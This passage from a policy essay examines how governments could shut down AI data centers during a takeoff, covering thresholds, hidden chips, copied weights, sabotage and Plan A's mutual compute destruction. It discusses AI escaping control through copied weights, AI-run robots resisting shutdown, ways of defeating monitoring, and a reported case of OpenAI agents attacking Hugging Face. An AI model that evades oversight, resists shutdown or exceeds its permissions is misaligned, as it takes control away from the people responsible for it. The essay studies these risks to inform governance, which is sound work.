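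*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model's performance eventually levels off with longer reasoning, and that getting further takes substantial research. A model as capable as GPT-4 might not be able to use most of a 100,000-fold increase in running compute. Longer reasoning also takes up chips, so a hidden group that gives each AI researcher ten times longer to think can run only a tenth as many of them at once. Longer reasoning therefore weakens a training threshold much more than it weakens a shutdown, which stops the chips whatever they are used for.

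### The dispute over thresholds

The machine learning researcher Sara Hooker, one of the main critics of compute thresholds, is quoted by Ansari as saying that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", so fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". The efficiency estimates support her first point. They range from 1.57-fold to 60-fold progress per year, so nobody can say how capable a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations will be in three years.

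In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend a more modest use of thresholds, as a first filter that picks out models for closer examination. Regulators can measure compute easily, and it correlates with capability. Tests of what a model can do would then supplement the threshold. The filter can flag some harmless models without doing much damage, since closer examination will clear them. The problem is dangerous models that fall below the threshold, because nobody examines them, and better algorithms make such models more common.

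Greater efficiency also helps the largest compute owners. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguish an "access effect", which lets more people reach a given capability, from a "performance effect", which lets everyone get more from the compute they have. Large owners therefore usually reach a new capability first, and they have moved on to something better by the time smaller groups catch up. Governments could use the delay to prepare defenses, perhaps with help from the stronger models.

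This is reassuring in normal times, but much less so after a shutdown. If the state has turned off the large data centers, their owners can't benefit from better algorithms, but a hidden group still can. That group could eventually have the best AI in operation. The argument also depends on the large owners being safe, yet a takeoff would probably begin in one of their data centers.

### Ways to keep a limit meaningful

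The simplest remedy is to lower the threshold every year. The EU act lets the European Commission change its threshold and designate models below it as a systemic risk, and from 2027 a California agency must recommend updates to that state's definitions every year. The right rate is hard to choose because it depends on how fast algorithms improve. If efficiency triples every year, the European threshold would have to fall to about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations after three years, which 1,000 H100s perform in 11 days. If efficiency grows 60-fold every year, the threshold would have to fall to about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> over the same period, which a single H100 performs in a day and a half, so the rule would cover students.

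Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a promising alternative to raw training compute. Regulators wouldn't have to keep lowering a threshold set in effective compute, because better algorithms would count toward it. But they would have to know how efficient each developer's methods were. Developers keep those methods secret and would have a reason to understate their efficiency.

Capability triggers avoid the problem because they don't depend on compute. A rule could apply, for instance, once a model can do a month of AI research without help, whether it got there through a large training run, distillation or longer reasoning. The disadvantage is that somebody has to build the model before anyone can test it. Barnett argues that governments should stop developers from training such models, because containing one means monitoring even the small clusters that could run it. Testing a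 model repeatedly during training would give an earlier warning, if the developer cooperated.

Capability scores could also reveal that AI progress as a whole was speeding up. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. It also falsely detected an acceleration in 38 percent of the simulations without one. At ten times today's pace, two months would bring 20 months of progress at today's rate. The method also works only if someone tests the newest models, which developers may be using only internally. A government could treat a positive result as a reason to investigate, but hardly as enough reason for a shutdown.

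Barnett also proposes restricting the research that makes compute limits less effective. He thinks governments would need some such restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. Inspectors could track leading researchers and interview them regularly, which may be feasible because fairly few people can advance the frontier. Researchers could still move to a country that refused to cooperate, and interviews would help little if AI systems were doing the research.

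Limiting the size of clusters would suit an emergency better than limiting training runs, because it also covers chips that are running AI researchers. Besides the agreement that starts at 16 H100s, *How to Catch a GPU* lists two proposals to require licensing or monitoring, one above the equivalent of about 100 H100s and the other above about 1,000. These limits would have to fall as algorithms improved. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, then two years from now 28 chips could do what takes 1,000 today, and inspectors would have to find clusters that small.

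## Hidden and stockpiled compute, and automated industry

A state can only shut down chips it can find. Most AI chips are in large data centers that are hard to hide, but even a small share of the world's chips could be enough to continue a takeoff. In the long term, robots could make a shutdown harder to enforce, and growing dependence on AI could make it too damaging to order.

### Where the remaining chips would be

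Smugglers have moved many AI chips into China despite US export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90 percent confidence, that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China this way by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's AI compute. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. These chips are hidden from the US government but not necessarily from the Chinese government, which could probably find many of them if it wanted a shutdown.

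Stored chips are harder to detect than running ones because they use no power and give off no heat. By the earlier estimates, chip designers had sold 4 to 8 million H100-equivalents that were not yet running at the end of 2025. Most were presumably on their way to known data centers, and there seems to be no public estimate of deliberate stockpiles. But with so many chips idle for ordinary reasons, a missing batch of 100,000 could easily be attributed to construction delays.

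Universities, companies and small cloud providers own many smaller clusters. Anyone combining them for one training run would have to keep sending updates between sites over slow connections. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful run of this kind reached only about 0.1 percent of a frontier model's scale. Copies of an AI that does research can work at separate sites much more easily, because each copy needs little contact with the others.

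Phones and personal computers are a poor substitute for AI chips. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a US–China deal, estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, according to the same post. Nobody could use that many in secret, though a small model could run on a few.

A government could also build undeclared data centers. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the AI Futures Project's estimate that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before a deal could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (80 percent confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The project says its members had different intuitions and remain very uncertain.

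The next table compares these amounts with 100,000 chips, the upper end of Barnett's estimate for training a frontier model. The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some chips twice.

| Location | H100-equivalents | Multiple of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 3 to 16 |
| Sold but not yet running at the end of 2025 | 4 to 8 million | 40 to 80 |
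| Owned by anyone except the five big American companies at the end of 2025 | Almost 6 million | Almost 60 |
| Secret Chinese sites, as a share of the total projected for the end of 2026 | 50,000 to 740,000 | 0.5 to 7 |

### How to find chips

Governments can start with the factories, since only a few can make advanced chips:

missing chips = chips made − chips located − chips scrapped

To notice that 1.5 percent of all chips are missing, officials need to know each of these numbers to within about 1 percent. Epoch AI's public sales estimates could be off by a factor of 1.5, so officials would need the manufacturers' records, preferably with serial numbers.

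Sales records show only where a chip went first. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* describes servers that Nvidia or its partners legally installed and tested in Southeast Asia. Dealers then allegedly took the servers apart, got them through customs under false pretenses and rebuilt them in China. An inspection on installation day would have found nothing wrong. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* notes that estimates of China's total compute vary widely and argues that the US government needs more information about cloud companies' activities and customers.

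Electricity use can reveal a large site. Each H100 in a cluster draws about 1.25 kilowatts, not counting cooling, according to Sastry and colleagues' figures. A cluster of 100,000 therefore needs 125 megawatts, which a utility would notice. A cluster of 1,000 needs 1.25 megawatts, which an operator could hide inside a factory, and 16 H100s need about as much as 16 American homes. Utility records also don't cover sites that run entirely on their own power plants.

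Almost all of this electricity turns into heat, which satellites with thermal cameras can detect if it leaves through coolers on the roof. An operator can release the heat into a river instead. The AI Futures Project imagined a covert Chinese data center under a hydroelectric dam, where the dam could supply both power and cooling water. Ordinary satellite images are most useful during construction, when a new substation or an unexplained excavation is still visible.

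Inspectors can settle doubts about a particular building, if its owner or government lets them in. Intelligence agencies can look for the people involved, since a large secret project needs builders, engineers and suppliers, any of whom might talk. Military sites would be especially difficult to check. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, thinks countries can verify many kinds of AI agreement, but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in areas such as weapons.

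These methods work over months and years. Suppose a country hides its chips at 100 sites, and each site independently has a 2 percent chance of being discovered in any year. The chance that all of them stay hidden is about 13 percent over a year but 96 percent over a week. A state that starts looking after a takeoff has begun will probably have to act on whatever list of sites it already has.

### The 98.5 percent estimate

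The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could together track down 98.5 percent of existing AI chips. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan, explains that most chips are in data centers the size of small cities, and that the two governments could trace the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Each government would then move its chips to licensed sites that the other could inspect. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, put the share of AI compute in large data centers that countries could declare at about 99 percent.

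If the world has 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, the missing 1.5 percent would be about 800,000, eight times Barnett's upper figure. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project thinks a secret project with this share would still need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage.

The project reasons that the hidden group would have far fewer chips than its competitors. In one branch of its scenario, a covert effort has about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2029, while the world has 200 million and uses about half of them for AI research. The covert effort therefore has about 1/200 as much compute for research. By the project's rule of thumb, that makes its research about 40 times slower, so work that takes everyone else three months would take it ten years.

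The danger from hidden compute depends heavily on how far AI has advanced when the hiding starts. *Additional research for Plan A* says that covert projects are much more worrying if a deal begins after AI has already automated coding. By the rule of thumb, research with 1.5 percent of the compute is about 19 times slower. If a takeoff was one month from completion when a state shut down all the chips it could find, a covert project with that share could finish it in about a year and a half.

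The estimate also assumes that the two governments cooperate and have time to prepare. Alexander says the equipment for monitoring each other's data centers would take one or two years to get ready. A state acting alone during an emergency would probably find a smaller share, and nobody has tried such a search even in peacetime.

Plan A would let monitored compute grow but hold back better algorithms, because ideas spread to a secret project more easily than chips do. This is meant to keep hidden projects behind. Forethought warns about what the extra compute could do if the deal collapsed, and that warning applies even if a shortage of chips would otherwise have prevented a fast takeoff.

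### MIRI's agreement and the Institute for Progress

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, proposes a stricter arrangement. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals but many universities and companies.

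The agreement would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 16 H100s would reach the lower threshold in 18 days and the higher one in about five years. A small group could break the approval rule fairly easily, but it would struggle to complete a banned run on one unmonitored cluster. The ban's threshold is also below the size of some past training runs, such as the one behind DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

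To find the chips, governments would combine sales records, mandatory reporting, power monitoring, intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, because remote methods aren't yet good enough. Existing AI services could continue, but the agreement would restrict research on better algorithms, which would make its limits less effective. Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist.

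Some of the groundwork doesn't need a treaty. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published 23 recommendations in response to a letter from more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies. The letter asked the US government to support tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The institute wants intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor compute without another country's cooperation, and the Commerce Department to track where American chips are sold. It also proposes a consortium of government and industry that would test monitoring equipment and coordinate building a fully verifiable data center. These are sensible preparations, but the need for test sites and research prizes suggests that much of the technology is still immature.

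### Why copied weights can outlast the large sites

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter (another name for a weight) for each token of text, while running the finished model takes about 2. If a model has *N* parameters and learns from *D* tokens, the compute used in training could run it for

6*ND* / 2*N* = 3*D* tokens.

Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. The same amount of compute could then process 45 trillion tokens, which is 90 million days of work by one AI researcher at the earlier rate of 500,000 tokens a day. The real total would be lower, because chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train models.

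Training needs so many chips mainly because developers want to finish within months. Running a model only requires enough memory to hold its weights. The weights of the leading open models take up one terabyte, which would fit in the memory of 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. The 16 chips that MIRI's agreement allows anyone to keep could therefore run a copy of such a model, with some memory left to process tasks. The 800,000 untracked H100-equivalents could run about 50,000 copies, each of which could handle several tasks at once.

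Closing the large data centers does not stop a model whose weights somebody has already copied to a portable drive. Copies of the model could keep writing software, attacking computer systems or doing AI research on clusters too small to show up in satellite images or utility records. A shutdown is therefore far more effective if it comes before a dangerous model exists, or at least before its weights leave the developer's buildings.

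### When machines replace the staff

Data centers are easier to shut down when they depend on human workers. Technicians can cut the power, guards can let the police in, and drivers can refuse to deliver fuel. A developer who wanted to defy a shutdown order would have to persuade many of them to risk prosecution.

Withdrawing repair crews would stop the chips only slowly. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faults in the processors and their memory interrupted the work about 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, even if every fault permanently disabled a chip and nobody replaced any, the cluster would lose only about 9 percent of its chips in a year. Cooling or power equipment might fail sooner, but a takeoff could be over before the lack of maintenance mattered, so in an emergency the staff are useful mainly because they can turn the machines off.

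A data center run by robots might have nobody inside to obey a shutdown order. If an AI system controlled the robots, it could use them to keep the doors locked or reconnect a severed cable. The state could still cut the power or fuel from outside, as long as people operated the substation and the pipeline.

Robots could also help an AI project rebuild. In a 2025 piece for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar described an "industrial explosion" in which robots and factories make more robots and factories. They think AI could first raise physical output tenfold within a few years by directing human workers. Robots would then replace the workers, and the stock of robots and factories might double about once a year with present physical technology. Much later, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

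If a state destroyed or seized all but a fraction *s* of an industry that doubles in a time *T*, the industry would recover after

*T* × log<sub>2</sub>(1/*s*).

| Doubling time | Recovery from 10 percent | Recovery from 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 1 month | 3.3 months | 6.6 months |
| 1 week | 3.3 weeks | 6.6 weeks |

The formula assumes that the surviving part can make everything it needs, including chips. That is far from true today. A new chip factory takes years to build and depends on ASML and other specialized suppliers in many countries.

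Robots are also spreading slowly by comparison. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024, 9 percent more than the year before. At that rate the number doubles every eight years. Most of these robots repeat a fixed set of movements in a factory designed around them, which is much easier than finding and replacing a broken part in a crowded server hall.

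Forecasters disagree about how quickly this could change. Plan A depicts economic growth of about 85 percent a year by 2032–33, with large numbers of robots doing the building, though Rodriguez and Cox stress that it is a proposal, not a prediction. *Additional research for Plan A* contrasts its author's expectation of explosive growth with the mainstream economic view that growth will stay at around 3 percent a year. If a software takeoff began in the next few years and lasted only weeks, industry would almost certainly still depend on people. If a country paused AI for a decade while robots spread, it might find AI much harder to shut down at the end of the pause than at the beginning.

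### The rising cost of a shutdown

Dependence on AI could weaken the off-switch sooner than robots do. The American economy produces about $30 trillion a year, or roughly $80 billion a day. If 1 percent of that output stopped whenever AI did, a week-long shutdown would cost about $6 billion. At 30 percent, it would cost about $170 billion. If the shutdown would prevent a $10 trillion loss, this increase would raise the probability of real danger required by the earlier rule for acting from about 0.06 percent to 1.7 percent.

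A sudden AI shutdown would do much harm beyond lost output. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. Hospitals postponed operations and airlines canceled thousands of flights. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but some organizations took days to recover. Recovery from an AI shutdown could be similarly difficult if hospitals used AI to schedule treatment, banks to check payments and grid operators to balance supply and demand. Workers might have forgotten how to do these jobs by hand, or might no longer work there. In Plan A's scenario, only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, so a general shutdown would stop most of the economy.

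A threat is hard to believe when carrying it out would do this much damage. A developer whose systems run hospitals and payments may expect officials to back down, as bankers may expect a rescue when their bank is too large to fail. The developer then has less reason to obey a milder order, such as a pause in research, because it doesn't fear a shutdown if it refuses. A company could make a shutdown less likely by putting research and essential services in the same buildings.

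Exempting essential services would make a shutdown more credible, but the exempt chips would add to the residual compute. If the United States exempted 5 percent of the 38 million H100-equivalents projected for the end of 2026, 1.9 million would keep running, which is 19 times Barnett's upper figure.

Inspectors could try to limit what those chips do. The AI Futures Project suggests removing the fast network that connects racks of chips during training. If the remaining connection carried 10 megabytes a second, sending one full update of a one-terabyte model from a single rack would take more than a day. Ordinary training would become very slow, but the chips could still run AI models that do research, so inspectors would also need a way to check what the models were working on.

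If developers kept research and customer services on separate sites, a state could stop the research without shutting down hospitals' systems. Kokotajlo also favors limits on how companies divide their compute, such as 80 percent for customers and 20 percent for research. The Institute for Progress wants any slowdown to move chips and staff from the riskiest research to serving customers and improving safety. Shifting resources to customers would make a partial pause much less disruptive, but it would also spread AI through the economy faster, making a complete shutdown more disruptive if the pause failed.

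Regular drills could keep some of the old procedures usable. A hospital might work without AI for one day each year, much as many already practice for power failures. But it would have to keep enough trained staff, and employing fewer people is one of the main reasons to adopt AI.

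## Disabling data centers in another country

A government can order a shutdown only on its own territory. The United States is in the best position to do so, since it hosted almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in May 2025, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). But if 28 percent of the 53 million H100-equivalents projected for the end of 2026 are in other countries, American officials could not directly shut down about 15 million of them. China's 10 percent share alone would be about 5 million, more than 50 times Barnett's upper figure for training a frontier model.

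The United States could order Amazon, Google and Microsoft to stop machines they own abroad, although the host government might order the companies to keep them running. The United States could also ask an ally to act. Neither step would stop a project backed by the Chinese government. The UN Charter allows force only in self-defense against an armed attack or with the approval of the Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. A takeoff might not count as an armed attack, however dangerous it was. A state that feared a takeoff in a rival country would have to sabotage the project, go to war over it or persuade the rival to stop.

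### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think states will choose sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which a state that bids aggressively for AI dominance can expect its rivals to disable the project. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time.

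They reason that a rival loses either way. If the project succeeds, its owner could dominate everyone else. If the owner loses control of the AI, everyone is in danger. The rival therefore has a strong motive to intervene before the project is finished, and can do so in increasingly drastic steps:

1. Spies find out what the project is doing and where.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage it, for example by tampering with the training data so that the finished model performs badly.
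3. Hackers openly attack the data center's cooling or a nearby power plant.
4. Armed forces strike the data center.
5. The state threatens targets unrelated to AI, or wider hostilities.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the earlier steps to make physical strikes unnecessary. They also argue that MAIM is already the default, because the major powers can do all of this today without a formal agreement. A state could bury its data centers, but that would add years of construction and still leave them open to hackers and insiders.

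To keep the standoff stable, they recommend that each power know which steps the other might take, so that it doesn't mistake a limited attack for the start of a war. They also recommend putting data centers far from cities, and suggest that inspectors could use AI systems that check a rival's computations and report only whether the computations break agreed rules.

Some evidence supports the claim that sabotage is feasible. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report warning that weaknesses in existing data centers could doom an American superintelligence project from the start. The usual precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, which wrecked about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009. But Stuxnet took years to prepare, and Iran soon replaced the machines.

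### Objections to MAIM

A state has to detect a takeoff to deter it. OpenAI took nine days to realize that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, even though it had all the logs. A foreign intelligence service would have to recognize dangerous research inside a cluster that looked from outside like one serving customers. Nuclear deterrence does not have this problem, because radar can detect missiles in flight. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique of the AI Futures Project's proposal, makes this comparison in its comments, with a hypothetical in which the only sign of a nuclear launch is a consensus among experts notorious for disagreeing.

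Sabotage is most effective early, when a project has few chips and few copies of its work, but there is little evidence then to justify it. By the time the evidence is convincing, the state may have only days left to act. An agency that has not already broken into the right network is unlikely to do so in that time.

An attack might also achieve less than the attacker hopes. If strikes destroyed 90 percent of a country's chips but new ones kept arriving on the old schedule, the stock would return to its original size in about eight months, much as it would after a domestic shutdown that let new data centers open. Striking the chip factories too would delay the recovery, but the most important ones are in Taiwan, so the war would probably spread. The attacked country could also give all its surviving chips to its leading developer. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 20 to 30 percent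 of the world's running chips at the end of 2025, so a tenth of America's chips might give one of them nearly as much compute as it had before.

Attacking data centers also risks escalation. A strike on data centers in Northern Virginia would mean one nuclear power attacking another in the suburbs of Washington. A leader who doubted that a takeoff was coming would be very unlikely to risk that, and a rival who knew this might not be deterred. Covert sabotage is less provocative, but each attack reveals a weakness that the victim can then repair. MAIM may well make states hesitate before an open race for dominance, but it is much less reliable as a way to stop a takeoff that has already started.

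### Attacks on data centers in wartime

Data centers have already become military targets. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) reports that Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and a third facility in Bahrain in March 2026, in retaliation for the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. Balents calls this the first deliberate physical attack on private data centers in military history. Iran's Revolutionary Guard then published a list of dozens of other possible targets, including sites run by Microsoft and Google.

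Amazon's services in the Emirates were still disrupted days later, and the company advised customers to move their work to other regions. A few drones can therefore shut down a large commercial data center for much longer than a diesel generator could power it. But Iran was already at war, and it was hitting sites in neighboring countries that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Customers who had a copy of their data elsewhere could also start again there.

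Microsoft reported in June 2022 that a Russian cruise missile had hit a Ukrainian government data center early in the invasion, but that the government kept working because it had moved its data to cloud servers abroad. A developer expecting an attack could also move a model's weights abroad.

Vogt and Kollars (2026), in *Data Center Warfare*, expect the huge campuses now under construction to become high-value targets. That makes them easier to disable, but also gives governments a reason to put air defenses around them.

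### Mutual compute destruction in Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, would replace this improvised threat with one that both sides accept in advance. The United States and China would ban rapid intelligence explosions and let each other monitor their data centers. If the deal broke down, each could destroy the compute that the other had built since signing it. The project calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

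Daniel Kokotajlo explains the arrangement in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026. It has two parts, either of which might be enough on its own:

- New American chips would need regular "continue" messages from China, and new Chinese chips would need them from the United States. If one country stopped sending them, the other's chips would stop, as they would with an expired license.
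- The United States would build its new data centers within China's reach, for example in Mongolia, and China would build its own within America's reach, for example in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country could send troops to seize the other's sites.

Kokotajlo expects staff to destroy their own chips if their site is about to be captured. This would kill far fewer people than missile strikes on buildings near a capital. A government that distrusted the messages because somebody might hack them could rely on the data centers' location instead. He doesn't insist on Canada or Mongolia, and thinks several countries would accept the data centers in return for money or influence over AI.

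Destroying the data centers is supposed to return both countries to roughly where they were before the deal. Without that, a country that was a year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033 because it had more chips. But the arrangement would take years to build, so it couldn't help with a takeoff that began before it was ready.

### Davidson's three challenges

Tom Davidson, whose critique for Forethought accepts the plan's basic logic, sees three ways in which mutual destruction could fail.

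**Detecting a violation in time.** If detection takes several days, the takeoff may already be over. A cheating country could also back up its model's weights and best algorithms in a safe place throughout the secret project, so that it would still have them if its data centers were destroyed. A one-terabyte set of weights, the size of the leading open models, takes less than 15 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit line. Davidson doubts that monitoring equipment could resist a state that had millions of expert-level AI systems searching the equipment for flaws. He suggests that all AI systems have safeguards against doing such work.

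Kokotajlo answers that research would be completely transparent. Research data centers would post their logs on a public website in real time, so rival companies and foreign governments could all look for violations. He contrasts this with monthly inspections, which would give a cheater a month to cheat between visits. Public logs should make open violations quick to spot and reduce the risk of one inspector being fooled, but they would help much less against a state that had learned to falsify them.

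**Destroying the compute quickly.** A delay of days at this stage could be just as dangerous. The cheating country could cause one by disrupting its rival's forces, flying in troops to defend its data centers, or secretly disabling the chips' off-switches beforehand. Davidson suggests banning each country's military from the area around its own data centers. Having two methods of destruction also helps, because the cheater would have to defeat both. Neither method recovers model weights that have already been copied elsewhere.

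A third power would make this harder. If Europe caught up, some of its data centers would have to be within America's reach and others within China's. The United States would then depend on China to destroy the ones within China's reach, and China and Europe could secretly cooperate on a takeoff that the United States couldn't stop.

Davidson worries most about whether a country would choose to destroy its rival's data centers. Suppose the United States breaks the deal. If China destroys the American data centers, it has to expect to lose its own, but if it does nothing, both countries keep their chips and race. The economic damage from destruction is certain and immediate, while the danger from the race may still be in dispute.

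Fear of retaliation supports nuclear deterrence but weakens Plan A. The United States refrains from launching missiles at Russia because it expects missiles in return. Plan A depends on China punishing a violation, and the same fear discourages China from doing so.

China might even fall further behind by acting. Each country would keep some older chips in storage, in proportion to what it owned before the deal, and the other country couldn't destroy them. By Davidson's figures for 2040, China would have a little over half as much compute as the United States before the destruction and a tenth as much afterward.

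The earlier rule for acting can include the chance *q* that destruction actually prevents the disaster:

*p* > *C*/(*qL*).

Suppose destroying the compute would do China 30 percent as much harm as the disaster, and has a 50 percent chance (*q*) of preventing it. China should then act only if it thinks the disaster is more than 60 percent likely. Stolen weights and slow detection both lower *q*, so failing at either of the first two challenges makes the third worse.

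*C* would also grow. Davidson argues that the countries would have to destroy chip factories too, because otherwise the cheater could quickly replace its chips. They would then have to destroy the robots that could rebuild the factories, which he says would mean destroying most of the physical economy. He points out that Nvidia's lobbying got export controls on its chips removed, and he expects far more pressure against an order like this.

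Kokotajlo agrees that the cost would be enormous and thinks it should be, because governments would be tempted to use a cheap way of destroying a rival's compute in a trade dispute. The threat to use an expensive one is credible only against something worse, and ordinary diplomacy can deal with lesser disagreements. He accepts that this could fail. For example, an American company might claim to have found a safe path to superintelligence, and other countries, only half convinced, might let it proceed to avoid wrecking their economies. He still considers that safer than the present race, since everyone would have had several more years to study the risks.

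This is a fair argument that the plan is better than no plan. It doesn't show that the threat would stop a takeoff when the evidence was ambiguous, which is probably when a government would need the threat to work.

Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers without human approval if they detect a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm would be catastrophic. The monitor in the earlier hypothetical example, which was wrong on 1 percent of ordinary days, would order a mistaken attack three or four times a year.

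A related problem, according to the critique of Plan A, is that the deal has no procedure for settling disputes before they escalate to destroying compute. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release, American regulators want it banned, and the two presidents shout and bargain until they agree. A country less dependent on AI might also destroy everyone's compute to gain an advantage. Kokotajlo replies in the comments that the plan improves on the status quo even without better rules, and he invites proposals for them.

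### What happens if the deal breaks after years of growth

Plan A holds back software while compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Davidson compares the growing stock of chips to dry tinder near a fire. The AI Futures Project's rule implies that the first increase would shorten a one-year takeoff to two weeks, and the two together to less than a day. The last estimate seems too short, because some experiments depend on the results of others. Even a takeoff of a few weeks would leave two governments little time to decide whether to destroy their economies.

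More companies and countries would also have enough chips to attempt a takeoff. Each would have reason to start first, for fear that another was about to. How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. Davidson notes that someone who already expects extinction with 99 percent probability has little to lose from a faster takeoff. But if someone puts the risk at 10 percent and thinks a shortage of compute would otherwise prevent a takeoff, the deal itself could create the danger.

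He leans toward the reverse policy, which would ban new data centers and chip factories and let software improve slowly. If that proved unsafe, governments could permit more chips later, but a country that had already built 100 times as many would be very reluctant to scrap them. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative and says he would be very happy with it. He prefers Plan A mainly because nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and because extra compute would let developers use safer but less efficient methods.

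### A jointly agreed halt

On September 25, 2026, after President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement the next day called the latter the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". As announced, the channel and dialogue don't commit either country to stopping anything, but they could make it possible for both governments to shut down their own data centers at the same time.

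Together the two countries host about 82 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022. Each could enforce a joint halt at home through its own police, utilities and companies, so neither would need missiles or data centers in Mongolia. The chips would survive, so a joint halt would be much easier to reverse than mutual destruction, and therefore easier to justify on weak evidence. It would also preserve each country's relative position, at least for a while.

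Cheating would matter less in a short halt than in a long one. If China secretly kept 1.5 percent of the world's compute running for a week, it would make as much progress as about nine hours with all the world's compute would allow, according to the AI Futures Project's rule. The larger risk is that one country doesn't stop at all. Ruling that out would require inspectors or monitoring equipment to be in place before the halt.

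Both governments would also have to believe the warning. The country where the takeoff was happening might not know about it or might think it was winning. Kokotajlo expects the United States to be the more reluctant of the two because it is ahead. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), published shortly before the summit, described the two countries as pursuing dramatically different AI strategies.

A channel also doesn't help if nobody answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two governments could reduce this risk by agreeing now on who takes the call, what evidence the caller will share, and a first pause short enough that neither side has to trust the other for long. Regular drills would show whether the people named could get their country's data centers stopped.

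The United States could also slow China without an agreement by pausing its own AI development, if Kokotajlo is right that Chinese developers get many of their ideas from American ones. A pause would slow China less once Chinese AI systems could do the research themselves.
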